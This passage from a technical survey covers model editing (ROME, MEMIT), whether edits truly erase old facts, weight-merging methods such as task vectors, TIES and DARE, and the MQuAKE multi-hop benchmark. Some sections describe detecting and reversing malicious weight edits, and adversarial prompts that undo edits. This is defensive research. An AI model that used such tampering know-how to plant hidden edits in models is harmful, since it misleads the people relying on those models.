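| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 84.3% | 75.4% | 30.9% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. These are the lenient scores described in the first section, so they are more useful as a historical record than as a measure of how reliable editing is.

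The differences were easier to see in free text. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model edited with ROME wrote that Curie worked with the physician Joseph Lister. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit. The model edited with MEND described Millikan as a medical scientist too. Fifteen volunteers compared texts produced after ROME and constrained fine-tuning edits for 50 facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

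A ROME edit also works in only one direction. Changing how the model completes sentences that start with "The Space Needle" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

### MEMIT: thousands of facts at once

ROME was a tool for studying how models store facts, and it did not scale to many edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, which introduced MEMIT, reported that when ROME was applied to GPT-J one fact after another, it worked well for 10 facts but began to degrade at 32.

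MEMIT no longer demands that every new pair be exact. For each layer it minimizes the sum of two errors:

Σ(old) ‖Ŵk − m‖² + Σ(new) ‖Ŵk − m‖²

where k is a key and m the output that should go with it. The first sum protects the old keys, and the second inserts the new facts. The solution is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the new keys, and R holds the shortfall for each new fact. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of ordinary text, multiplied by a number λ, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old keys count.

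In the worked example, if C₀ is the identity matrix and there is one new fact, MEMIT makes half of ROME's change. The layer returns (0.4, 0.8) for the subject instead of the wanted (0, 1), but the unwanted shift for (1, 0) is also halved. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of the same objective, which is to preserve old associations while memorizing new ones. ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT only reduces the error in it, which allows a single formula for a whole batch of facts.

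The first sum in MEMIT's objective is a term protecting what the model already knows, although Suresh and Hariharan write that the objective has no such term. It doesn't guarantee protection, because the objective balances errors on old associations against errors on new ones and the sum relies on a sample of old keys. AlphaEdit, the later method that they tested, instead confines each change to directions in which the sampled old keys have almost no component.

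MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), so that no single layer has to change very much. It first finds the vector that the stream should contain after layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between that vector and the present one, recalculates the activations, and edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing. This continues until layer 8 supplies the rest.

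After 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% for efficacy, 88.6% for generalization and 73.7% for locality, which was 83.5% in the unedited model. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three. MEND hardly changed the model. Fine-tuning reached 99.4% efficacy, but the model could no longer write fluent text. MEMIT's scores were slightly lower on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights. Some relations were harder to edit than others, and every method had trouble changing which sport an athlete plays.

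### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues supported their account by comparing averages, which showed that tracing pointed to the middle layers at the last subject token and that ROME's edits also generalized best there. These averages don't show whether tracing is informative about an individual fact, which Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023).

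The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one to measure every layer's effect. Many had their largest effect outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers, one at a time, and measured how close the probability of the new answer came to 100%. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should work better at layers with a large tracing effect.

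Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

One possible objection to this design is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little failure for tracing to predict. But the researchers reached the same conclusion when they repeated the analysis with scores for paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, another model, another dataset and another way of locating facts.

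They also tried other tasks, in case inserting a falsehood was the wrong one to test. They erased facts, strengthened them, and trained the model to give the right answer even when noise hid the subject, as it does in tracing. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points of additional variation. The link was clearest in the noisy-subject task, which has little practical use.

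Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition at layer 6 can outweigh what layers 16 to 20 contribute. A successful edit at one layer therefore doesn't show that the old fact was stored there. This weakens one of Meng and colleagues' arguments, since they took ROME's success as evidence for their account of storage.

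Tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact while the model processes a prompt, but it doesn't show which weights to change to edit that fact. It led researchers to focus on the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better on average there than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so larger models might behave differently.

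The result of tracing can depend on the prompt's wording, even when it is read only as a map of activations. When Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL, they got layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. These are single cases, but an editing method that relied on tracing would have had three candidate layers for one fact.

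### Whether an edit erases the old fact

A fact that an edit overrides may still be in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a common way to bring such facts back. They made thousands of separate CounterFact edits with ROME and trained a single mask for all of them. The mask is a table of ones and zeros the same size as the edited weight matrix, and each zero in it sets the matching weight to zero. Training rewarded masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, removed few weights and kept the model's other predictions close to the original's. They also trained masks for one of the layers that MEMIT edits.

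The researchers then applied each mask to edits that had played no part in its training.

| Editor and model | Weights removed from the layer | Old answer beats new one | Top answer same as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
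| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

They also kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it, by producing a strong signal that later attention layers weight too heavily.

The first part of the conclusion, that the old fact often survives, has good support. A mask trained on other facts cannot contain the old answers for facts it has not seen, so most of the information must come from the model itself. Some successes may be luck, because the 1,700 ROME test edits share only 204 different old answers and a mask could favour common ones. Reversal still worked on relations absent from the mask's training data, for 77% of the edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2.

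ROME's formula also gives reason to expect the old fact to survive an edit. The method adds Δ to one matrix and leaves every other weight unchanged, so subtracting Δ would restore the original model exactly, and weakening it enough may bring back the old answer. Holmov and colleagues reversed more than 90% of edits just by setting to zero the 30% of weights that had changed most. Being able to reverse edits therefore doesn't prove that they all share a special mechanism.

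The trained mask does show that the edits have something in common, because it needs to remove far fewer weights, and only 18% of those are among the weights that ROME altered strongly. But all the edits came from the same procedure applied to the same layer, which alone could give them a common structure.

The evidence about attention is weaker. Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer's output raised the score of the answer token. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP layer raised it by 4.55, compared with 0.13 for the original fact in the original model. Later attention layers also contributed more than before. However, an attention layer's contribution depends on both how strongly it weights a position and the vector at that position. If the edit places a much larger vector at the subject, attention will contribute more even if its weighting stays the same.

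Holmov and colleagues may be right, since they cite earlier work that found excessive attention scores on edited subjects. The simpler explanation is that the edit writes the new answer so strongly that normal copying is enough for the model to output it, and their own measurements fit this equally well. To tell the two explanations apart, one could hold the attention weights at their pre-edit values and check whether the edit still works.

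Blocking the masked weights made ROME's edits succeed less often, but 38% still succeeded, so edits do not always need those weights. The mask was also designed to hinder edits by favouring old answers. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen weights would show how much of the drop comes from general damage to the layer.

### Detecting and reversing edits

A method that needs no training gives more direct evidence that old facts survive. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) consider a defender who has a maliciously edited model but neither the original weights nor any information about the edit. The defender uses singular value decomposition to write a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from largest to smallest. ROME's change is itself a rank-one matrix and tends to be large, so it should appear among the first terms. The defender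 deletes the first few terms and keeps the rest.

| Model edited with ROME | Original output back after deleting one term | Best result | New answer remaining at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | 94% (11 terms) | 1% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80% (14 terms) | 2% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 5% | 80% (15 terms) | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 32% | 63% (13 terms) | 26% |

In GPT-2 XL, the largest term points in almost the same direction as ROME's change, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. In Llama 3, the similarity is only 0.20, and the edit is spread over several terms. Llama 3 did about as well on six standard language tasks after the edit was reversed as it did before the reversal.

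Removing the new answer was easier than recovering the old one. Before any edit, Llama 3 continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets". An edit changed the answer to soccer. Deleting the terms removed the edit along with some of the detail around it, and the model then wrote "for the New York Jets".

Youssef and colleagues can also work out what an edit was meant to make the model say. They put several hundred edited matrices into a model one at a time, always with the same meaningless input, and trained the surrounding weights to output each edit's new answer. Given a matrix it had not seen, the trained model named the new answer in 88% to more than 99% of cases, depending on the model and editing method. It still did so in at least 85% of cases for relations that were absent from the training data. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, in which the edit makes its new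 answer so probable that traces of it show even when the input doesn't mention the subject. Unlike earlier detectors, this method doesn't need a list of suspect facts to check, but it does need many similar example edits to train on.

Deleting the largest terms removes useful edits along with harmful ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse only chosen edits, assuming that a detector had already identified the facts to reverse. Their method learns which entries of the vectors in the largest terms to shrink so that those facts change back, while disturbing other tokens in the prompt as little as possible.

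They made 100 CounterFact edits and then reversed 50 of them. In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, the model's next token matched the original model's for 96% of the reversed facts. For the 50 edits they wanted to keep, it matched the edited model's 74% of the time, compared with 21% when they deleted the largest terms entirely. With MEMIT in Llama 3, the match rates fell to 59% for the reversed facts and 55% for the edits they wanted to keep.

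A simpler alternative was to use AlphaEdit to change the chosen facts back. This preserved more of the other edits on CounterFact, but the new method usually preserved more on zsRE, an older set of questions. Edits can therefore be partly separated within a weight matrix when there are few of them, but less so when MEMIT has spread them over several layers of a newer model.

### Edits that come undone

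A prompt can be enough to bring back a fact that an edit replaced, with no further change to the weights. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes "superficial editing", in which a model passes the usual tests but returns to its old answer under certain prompts. With one kind of adversarial prompt, the measure of reversion reached 70% for an editor called PMET and 73% for AlphaEdit, although both had high efficacy scores. According to a summary by Holmov and colleagues, the paper traces the reversions partly to particular attention heads (units that work side by side in an attention layer) in later layers. Later attention can therefore carry the old answer as well as the new one, so it is harder to see attention simply as the way an edit suppresses the old fact.

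Further training can also remove an edit, sometimes without restoring the original answer. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), the edits that disappeared after fine-tuning tended to involve rare words, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. In one case, an edit had changed the model's answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after fine-tuning the model answered "London".

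## From 2022: combining models by averaging and adding their weights

ROME and MEMIT calculate a weight change for each new fact. Merging instead reuses the weights of already trained models. Plain averaging works well for some models and ruins others, depending mainly on whether the models started from the same weights.

### Why unrelated networks rarely average well

Take a tiny network with one input x, two hidden units and one output:

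f(x) = v₁ · max(0, w₁x) + v₂ · max(0, w₂x)

Network A has input weights w = (1, −1) and output weights v = (1, 1). Its first unit responds to positive inputs and its second to negative ones, so together they compute the absolute value of x. Network B has w = (−1, 1) and v = (1, 1). It also computes the absolute value, with the same two units in the opposite order. Averaging the two networks' weights gives w = (0, 0), so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

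The first section mentioned this freedom to reorder units, which researchers call permutation symmetry. In a layer of any size, a permutation matrix P reorders the units and the next layer undoes the reordering:

W₂Pᵀ · g(PW₁x) = W₂ · g(W₁x)

This holds because g acts on each unit separately and PᵀP is the identity matrix. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) estimates that a network with three layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings. Two networks that start from different random weights almost never end up with the same ordering.

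Git Re-Basin reorders the units of one network to match the other before averaging. Its fastest version looks for the ordering that maximizes the sum of the products of corresponding weights. In the example, that sum is 0 for networks A and B (−2 from the input weights and +2 from the output weights). Swapping B's two units raises it to 4 and makes the networks identical, so averaging them leaves the weights unchanged.

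In a deep network, the best order for the units in one layer depends on the order in neighbouring layers, and Ainsworth and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can be expected to find the best combination. They therefore fix every layer but one, find the best order for that layer, and repeat this for other layers until nothing changes. This takes seconds to a few minutes and needs no data. A second method pairs units that respond to the same inputs. A third finds the order by training the averaged network, which gives the best results but takes far more computation.

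To measure success, they used the loss barrier, which is the highest rise in error on the straight line between two networks:

barrier = max L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

where L is the error and λ runs from 0 to 1. After alignment, the barrier disappeared between two image-recognition networks trained separately on a set of small pictures called CIFAR-10. On the larger ImageNet, alignment lowered the barrier without removing it. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect. Alignment therefore works partly because ordinary training tends to find solutions of a suitable kind.

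Aligning networks in pairs can give inconsistent results when there are more than two. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, used Git Re-Basin to map network A onto B, then onto C, and then back onto A. The result differed from the original A because each pair had been aligned separately. Crisostomi's method aligns every network to one common ordering, so mapping A through the others and back always recovers the original A.

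### Why fine-tuned copies can be averaged

People who merge language models can usually skip alignment, because copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model inherit the order of its neurons, and fine-tuning changes the weights too little to disrupt that order. *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) measured the size of this change in Laya, a model with 421 million weights that answers multiple-choice questions about short texts. A typical fine-tune changed the weights by 0.44% of their overall size.

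Two models are linearly mode connected if the error stays low all along the straight line between their weights. In 2019, Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of networks from a shared checkpoint, giving each copy its data in a different order. Crisostomi recounts that copies of standard image models were linearly mode connected if the checkpoint came after an early phase of training, because both copies then ended up in the same region of low error.

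Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give an upper limit on the harm from averaging two models:

L(θ_avg) − ½(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)) ≤ (M/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where M limits how quickly the slope of the error can change. A shared starting point helps because it keeps the distance between the models small. The formula sets only a ceiling, though, and a pair of distant models may still average well. Khan and colleagues compared 22 pairs and found no sign that the barrier grew with the squared distance.

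They also found that a model with weights between those of two others can score higher than a straight line between their scores would predict. Laya's released version scored 72.9% on general questions, and a fine-tuned version scored 92.6%. The model with weights halfway between the two scored 89.6%, above the midpoint of their scores, 82.75%.

### Model soups and Fisher averaging

Developers often fine-tune the same model several times with different settings and keep the best version. Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2022 to average the versions instead, and called the result a model soup:

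θ_soup = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / k

A soup runs as fast as a single model, whereas combining the answers of k models requires running all k. The gain in accuracy may be small. Four Laya models that differed only in the randomness of training had an average accuracy of 92.1%, and their soup scored 92.5%, a difference within the margin of error.

A plain average gives every model an equal say over every weight. Matena and Raffel suggested in 2021 that a model should count for more where its answers depend more on the weight in question. They measure this with the Fisher information F, the average squared change in the log-probability of the model's outputs per unit change in the weight:

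θⱼ = (F₁ⱼθ₁ⱼ + F₂ⱼθ₂ⱼ) / (F₁ⱼ + F₂ⱼ)

Here θ₁ⱼ is weight j in model 1, and F₁ⱼ is its Fisher information. If a weight is 1 in the first model and 3 in the second, with Fisher information of 9 and 1, the plain average is 2. The Fisher average is 1.2, close to the value in the model that is more sensitive to that weight. Unlike plain averaging, this method requires running both models on suitable data and computing gradients.

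### Task vectors

Ilharco and colleagues (2022) shifted attention from the weights to the changes that fine-tuning makes. They defined a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones, and built new models by arithmetic on these vectors:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Adding the vectors of two models is meant to combine their skills, and subtracting a vector is meant to remove a behaviour. For example, fine-tuning a model on toxic text and subtracting the resulting vector from the original model makes the original model's output less toxic. The coefficients λ scale each change. With k models and every λ equal to 1/k, the formula reduces to the plain average, so a soup is a special case of task arithmetic.

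Khan and colleagues trained four Laya specialists, each with one extra skill: coping with renamed answer options, sorting personnel requests, ignoring instructions planted in the text, and reading long padded texts. They computed each task vector by subtracting the weights of a plain fine-tune from the specialist's weights. Adding half of a vector brought between 33% and 83% of the specialist's improvement, depending on the skill, so the improvement is not proportional to the fraction of the vector added. The vectors also worked on other copies of the plain fine-tune that had not been trained on the specialist's data, where a full vector brought between 61% and 103% of the improvement on average.

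### TIES and DARE

Two task vectors can push the same weight in opposite directions, and adding them then weakens both changes. To deal with this, TIES, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, first sets all but the largest entries (in magnitude) of each vector to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining entries and averages only those with the same sign as the total.

The table works this through for two vectors with three entries each, of which TIES keeps the largest two.

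| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 2 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Change B | 1 | −0.2 | 3 |
| Plain average | 1.5 | −0.05 | 1 |
| A after trimming | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| B after trimming | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Elected sign | + | none | + |
| TIES result | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |

The plain average cuts B's large change to the third weight from 3 to 1. TIES keeps all of it but discards A's change of −1, which is a loss if A's skill depended on that weight. In practice, the TIES result is multiplied by a coefficient λ before it is added to the model's weights.

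DARE, which Yu and colleagues proposed the same year, thins each vector at random. It sets each entry to zero with probability p and divides the others by 1 − p:

τ̃ⱼ = mⱼτⱼ / (1 − p)

where mⱼ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. With p = 0.9, about a tenth of the entries survive, each ten times as large, so the expected value of every entry stays the same. Yu and colleagues argued that the changes made by fine-tuning are highly redundant, and that thinned vectors should get in each other's way less often.

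### Merging with singular vectors

The methods so far treat a model's weights as one long list. Task singular vectors, a method from Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues, keep each layer's change as a matrix. Singular value decomposition, which the defender in the previous section used to find edits, writes the change for task i as

Δᵢ = UᵢSᵢVᵢᵀ

The columns of Vᵢ are the input directions the change responds to, the columns of Uᵢ are the output directions it adds, and the diagonal matrix Sᵢ holds their strengths. A few terms account for most of the useful change. Crisostomi reports that keeping only 1/T of the storage for T tasks preserves 99% of the accuracy.

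To merge the tasks, the method puts their strongest columns side by side in two matrices, U and V. It replaces each with the nearest matrix whose columns are all at right angles, Û and V̂, and computes

Δ_merged = ÛSV̂ᵀ

Suppose task A's change responds to the input direction (1, 0) and task B's to (0.6, 0.8). If we simply add the changes, an input of (1, 0) triggers A's change at full strength and B's at 0.6. If we first turn each direction about 18 degrees away from the other, so that they are at right angles, the same input triggers A's change at 0.95 and B's at 0.32. This slightly weakens A's change and reduces the interference from B by nearly half.

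### How the methods compare

Khan and colleagues merged the four Laya specialists by several methods, and also trained a single model on all the data together.

| Method | Specialists' improvement kept | General accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Average (λ = 0.25) | 52% | +1.7 |
| Task vectors at half strength (λ = 0.5) | 75% | +1.1 |
| Task vectors at full strength (λ = 1) | 42% | −9.0 |
| TIES, usual setting | 64% | +1.5 |
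| TIES, best setting | 76% | +1.1 |
| DARE, p = 0.9, λ = 1 | 38% | −9.5 |
| Training on all the data (two runs) | 116% and 120% | +0.9 and +0.3 |

The choice of λ mattered as much as the choice of method. TIES did better than a plain average, but task vectors at half strength scored almost the same as TIES at its best setting. The researchers picked both settings on the test questions, so both scores are biased upward. Choosing signs alone kept 59% of the improvement from TIES, while trimming alone kept 31%.

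DARE did not repair the damage from adding the vectors at full strength. Its formula gives little reason to expect that it would, since the thinned vectors add up, on average, to the same total as the originals. The model performed about as well after DARE dropped 90% of the vectors' entries as before, which supports the claim that the changes are redundant.

Researchers usually test merging on image models. *Dual-Tuned Experts* (Georgakilas, Panariello and colleagues, 2026), for example, merges versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In such tests, researchers tell the merged model which task each image belongs to and keep a separate classifier for each task, so only the rest of the network has to work for every task.

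| Method | 8 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate fine-tuned model for each task | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Average | 65.8% | 60.8% |
| Task arithmetic | 70.1% | 60.8% |
| TIES | 73.4% | 62.4% |
| Singular-vector merging | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| No merging: original model, newly trained classifiers | 79.0% | 81.7% |

Singular-vector merging scored far higher than the older methods, but with 20 tasks every merge did worse than leaving the network unchanged and training only the classifiers. Georgakilas and colleagues then trained the classifiers first and fine-tuned the rest of the network around them. This raised the 20-task score to 81.2% for plain averaging and 84.7% for singular-vector merging. The best of these merges scored three points higher than training only the classifiers. All these scores measure performance on whole tasks, so they are weak evidence of which individual facts survive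 merging.

### Why adding task vectors works: separate effects

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) proposed that task arithmetic works when each task vector affects only its own task. They called this weight disentanglement. For an input x from task i, it requires

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀ + αᵢτᵢ)

and for an input from none of the tasks, the merged model must behave like the original.

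Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, object that this describes success without explaining it. To look for a cause, they assume that the weight changes are small enough for the output to respond to them in a straight line:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

Adding another task's vector τⱼ then shifts the output by τⱼ · ∇f(x; θ₀). Disentanglement holds if this product is zero for every input x from task i, because adding τⱼ then has no first-order effect on the output for task i.

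The definition suits tasks with clearly separate inputs, such as reading digits and recognizing cars, but it fits some popular uses of merging less well. Crisostomi's example is merging a coding model with a Japanese-speaking model to get one that codes in Japanese. If a request to code in Japanese belongs to neither model's training task, a perfectly disentangled merge should answer it as the original model would. The new ability must come from the two changes acting together, which disentanglement does not explain.

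A similar separation condition gives an exact result when one combines the models' output probabilities instead of their weights. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, multiply the original model's probability for each token by the ratio by which each specialist changes it:

p(token) ∝ p₀ · (p₁/p₀) · (p₂/p₀)

Suppose the original model copies its input, one specialist also changes every A to B, and another changes every C to D. When the input is an A, the second specialist behaves like the original, so its ratio is 1 and the first specialist decides the output. Kumar and colleagues prove that the combination performs both tasks as long as no two specialists differ from the original at the same token. However, all the models must run at every step, which merging avoids. In Laya, simpler ways of combining outputs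 kept 26% to 54% of the specialists' improvement, no better than merging.

### Why adding task vectors works: separate features

Liu and colleagues trace disentanglement to what they call task-feature specialization. They treat each column of a weight matrix as a feature and assume that different tasks rely on entirely different columns, so fine-tuning on one task does not change the other task's columns. This and the straight-line approximation are enough to prove disentanglement. They also derive that different tasks' columns must be at right angles to each other.

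The paper acknowledges that real tasks share features, so the assumption rarely holds. Its practical method, OrthoReg, adds a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight change towards right angles to each other. This improved several kinds of task arithmetic in the paper's experiments.

As evidence, Liu and colleagues show that the angles between columns in a pretrained CLIP model cluster tightly around 90 degrees. This is weak support, because random vectors in a space with many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Two random vectors with 768 entries, the width of that model, are typically within two or three degrees of a right angle. The improvement from OrthoReg is better evidence that the geometry matters, though it does not show that tasks use separate features.

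### Why adding task vectors works: the link to joint training

*On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) derives a different explanation from the training process. Suppose that each model takes a single step of gradient descent from θ₀, using all of its data at once and a step size η. Its task vector is then

τₜ = −η∇Lₜ(θ₀)

Adding the vectors with coefficient α gives

θ₀ + αΣτₜ = θ₀ − αηΣ∇Lₜ(θ₀)

which is exactly one step, of size αη, on the sum of all the tasks' errors. In this case merging and joint training produce the same model.

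From the second step on, adding task vectors and training jointly give different results, because each model now computes its gradient at a different point. Suppose one weight starts at 0, the errors are ½(θ − 2)² for task A and ½(θ + 1)² for task B, η is 0.1 and α is 1. After one step, training on A has moved the weight to 0.2 and training on B has moved it to −0.1. The sum is 0.1, the same as with joint training. After two steps, the task vectors add up to 0.19, while joint training gives 0.18. At the end of training, A reaches 2 and B reaches −1, which add up to 1, while joint training settles at 0.5. Scaling the sum by one half would correct it here, but only because both error curves have the same curvature.

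The exact result assumes one pass of full-batch gradient descent, but real fine-tuning takes many steps on small batches. The difference after two steps is of order η², so the approximation is best for short training with small steps. This fits the common observation that heavily trained specialized models merge badly.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, explain that observation with a bound on the merged model's error. Training the specialists for longer reduces error on the training data but makes the merged model more sensitive to the particular examples each specialist saw. Accuracy should therefore rise and then fall with longer training, and they found this pattern across thousands of image models. They assume that gradients change smoothly, that their random variation has a limit, and that the tasks do not differ too much.

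Under their theory, TIES and DARE also tighten the error bound by reducing differences between tasks. DARE's failure on Laya doesn't contradict this, because a lower bound of this kind doesn't guarantee a lower error. But it does show that the bound is a poor guide to choosing a method.

### Putting the explanations to the test

Khan and colleagues turned explanations like these into ten numerical predictions before running their main experiments. One prediction held, one held in part, seven failed and one could not be tested.

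The researchers' prediction about the limits of the gradient explanation was the one that held. They expected joint training, after four passes over the data in small batches, to beat the average of the specialists by at least ten points. It won by 68 points in one run and 65 in the other. The jointly trained model's weights were no closer to the specialists' average than those of an ordinary fine-tune. The one-step equivalence may describe how fine-tuning begins, but it did not hold for these finished models.

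The prediction that task vectors closer to right angles merge better could not be tested, because all six pairs of specialists had almost the same similarity, between 0.42 and 0.47 on a scale where 0 means a right angle. Even this similarity was misleading, because Khan and colleagues had subtracted the same plain fine-tune from every specialist, so all the vectors shared its random variation. After removing this shared variation, they estimated that only about 3% of a vector's squared length reflected the specialist's training data. The rest was noise that would differ from one training run to the next. Measurements of whole task vectors may therefore reveal little about the part responsible for the skill.

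One of the other explanations that failed is that skills the original model already has merge better, though this was tested on only four skills. All of these results come from one small model and synthetic questions, so they are stronger evidence that an explanation doesn't always hold than that it never holds.

### Better weights outside the task vectors

Nearly all these methods end by choosing coefficients for the task vectors, often using extra labelled data. With nine task vectors, they can search in only nine directions for a good model, although the model has millions of weights. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether there are better weights outside those directions.

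Yang and colleagues started from merged models and used the same extra data to adjust all the weights by gradient descent or, for language models, to train LoRA adapters. On nine image tasks, this training raised accuracy by 9 to 20 points, depending on the merging method. They then split each change in the weights into a part that some combination of task vectors could have produced and a part that none could. The first part alone changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so almost all of the improvement needed the second.

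Gradient descent was not essential. In another test, the researchers allowed just one direction beyond the task vectors and tried random points in the enlarged space. This raised the best score for task arithmetic from 65.1% to 68.8% on the smallest image model but made no clear difference on the language model Qwen3-1.7B.

Adjusting every weight by gradient descent can work less well than choosing coefficients when data are very scarce. With nine tasks, gradient descent worked better even with one example per class. With two tasks and far fewer classes, it overfitted the few examples, and choosing coefficients worked better until more data became available.

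A sum of task vectors can work without being the best choice, so the finding does not refute the explanations of task arithmetic. But a fair comparison should now include fine-tuning the original model on the extra data, which beat task arithmetic, TIES and DARE with their best coefficients on the image tasks. Fine-tuning from a merged model did better still, so merging helped most as a starting point for a little joint training.

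A model's activations may also predict better than its weights whether a merge will work. In *To Align or Not To Align*, Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) gave pairs of fine-tuned image models the same pictures. For each picture, they listed the ten others that each model represented most similarly, and counted how many appeared on both lists. Across 392 merges, a score based on this overlap had a correlation of 0.70 with the accuracy the merged model retained, compared with 0.25 for a standard measure of overall similarity. The score accounts for about half of the variation in retained accuracy, so it is useful for choosing which pairs to try first.

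### Merging in released models

Developers use averaging at several points in building a model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta averaged checkpoints from the last phase of pretraining to produce the final pretrained model. At each stage of fine-tuning, Meta then averaged versions trained with different data or settings. Cohere used merging more ambitiously for its model Command A. Its 2025 report describes how separate teams trained specialist models in areas such as code and mathematics, then merged them into one model.

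Crisostomi likewise finds that companies mostly average versions trained for the same purpose, while the open-source community more often merges models with different skills. By Crisostomi's count, merging produced roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. People also merge a fine-tuned model with the original to recover general skills that fine-tuning weakened. One group did this with a language model for animal sounds that had become worse at following instructions.

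## From 2023: whether the consequences of an edit follow

ROME and MEMIT did well on CounterFact, but that benchmark does not test what follows from an edit. In 2023 two groups built tests that do, and the editing methods did badly on both. The results drew attention to a different approach, which leaves the original weights unchanged and stores new facts outside them.

### MQuAKE: questions that need several facts

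Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, wrote questions that require a chain of facts, in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next. For example, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" once rested on two triples:

(United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson)

(Boris Johnson, spouse, Carrie Johnson)

If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak in the first triple, the answer should also change to Akshata Murty, provided the model knows whom Sunak married. Each fact in the chain is called a "hop", so this is a two-hop question.

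The researchers took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata and dropped any with a fact that GPT-J could not recall. ChatGPT wrote three versions of the question for each chain. In the main set, the edits are random falsehoods. One pair of edits makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E and moves his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. When asked where the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered, the model should then answer Beijing instead of Emeryville. A second set has 1,868 questions about real changes between 2021 and 2023.

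The table gives results for GPT-J on 3,000 questions from the main set, with separate edits for each question. A question counted as correctly answered if the model got any of its three versions right.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (old answers) | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
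| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

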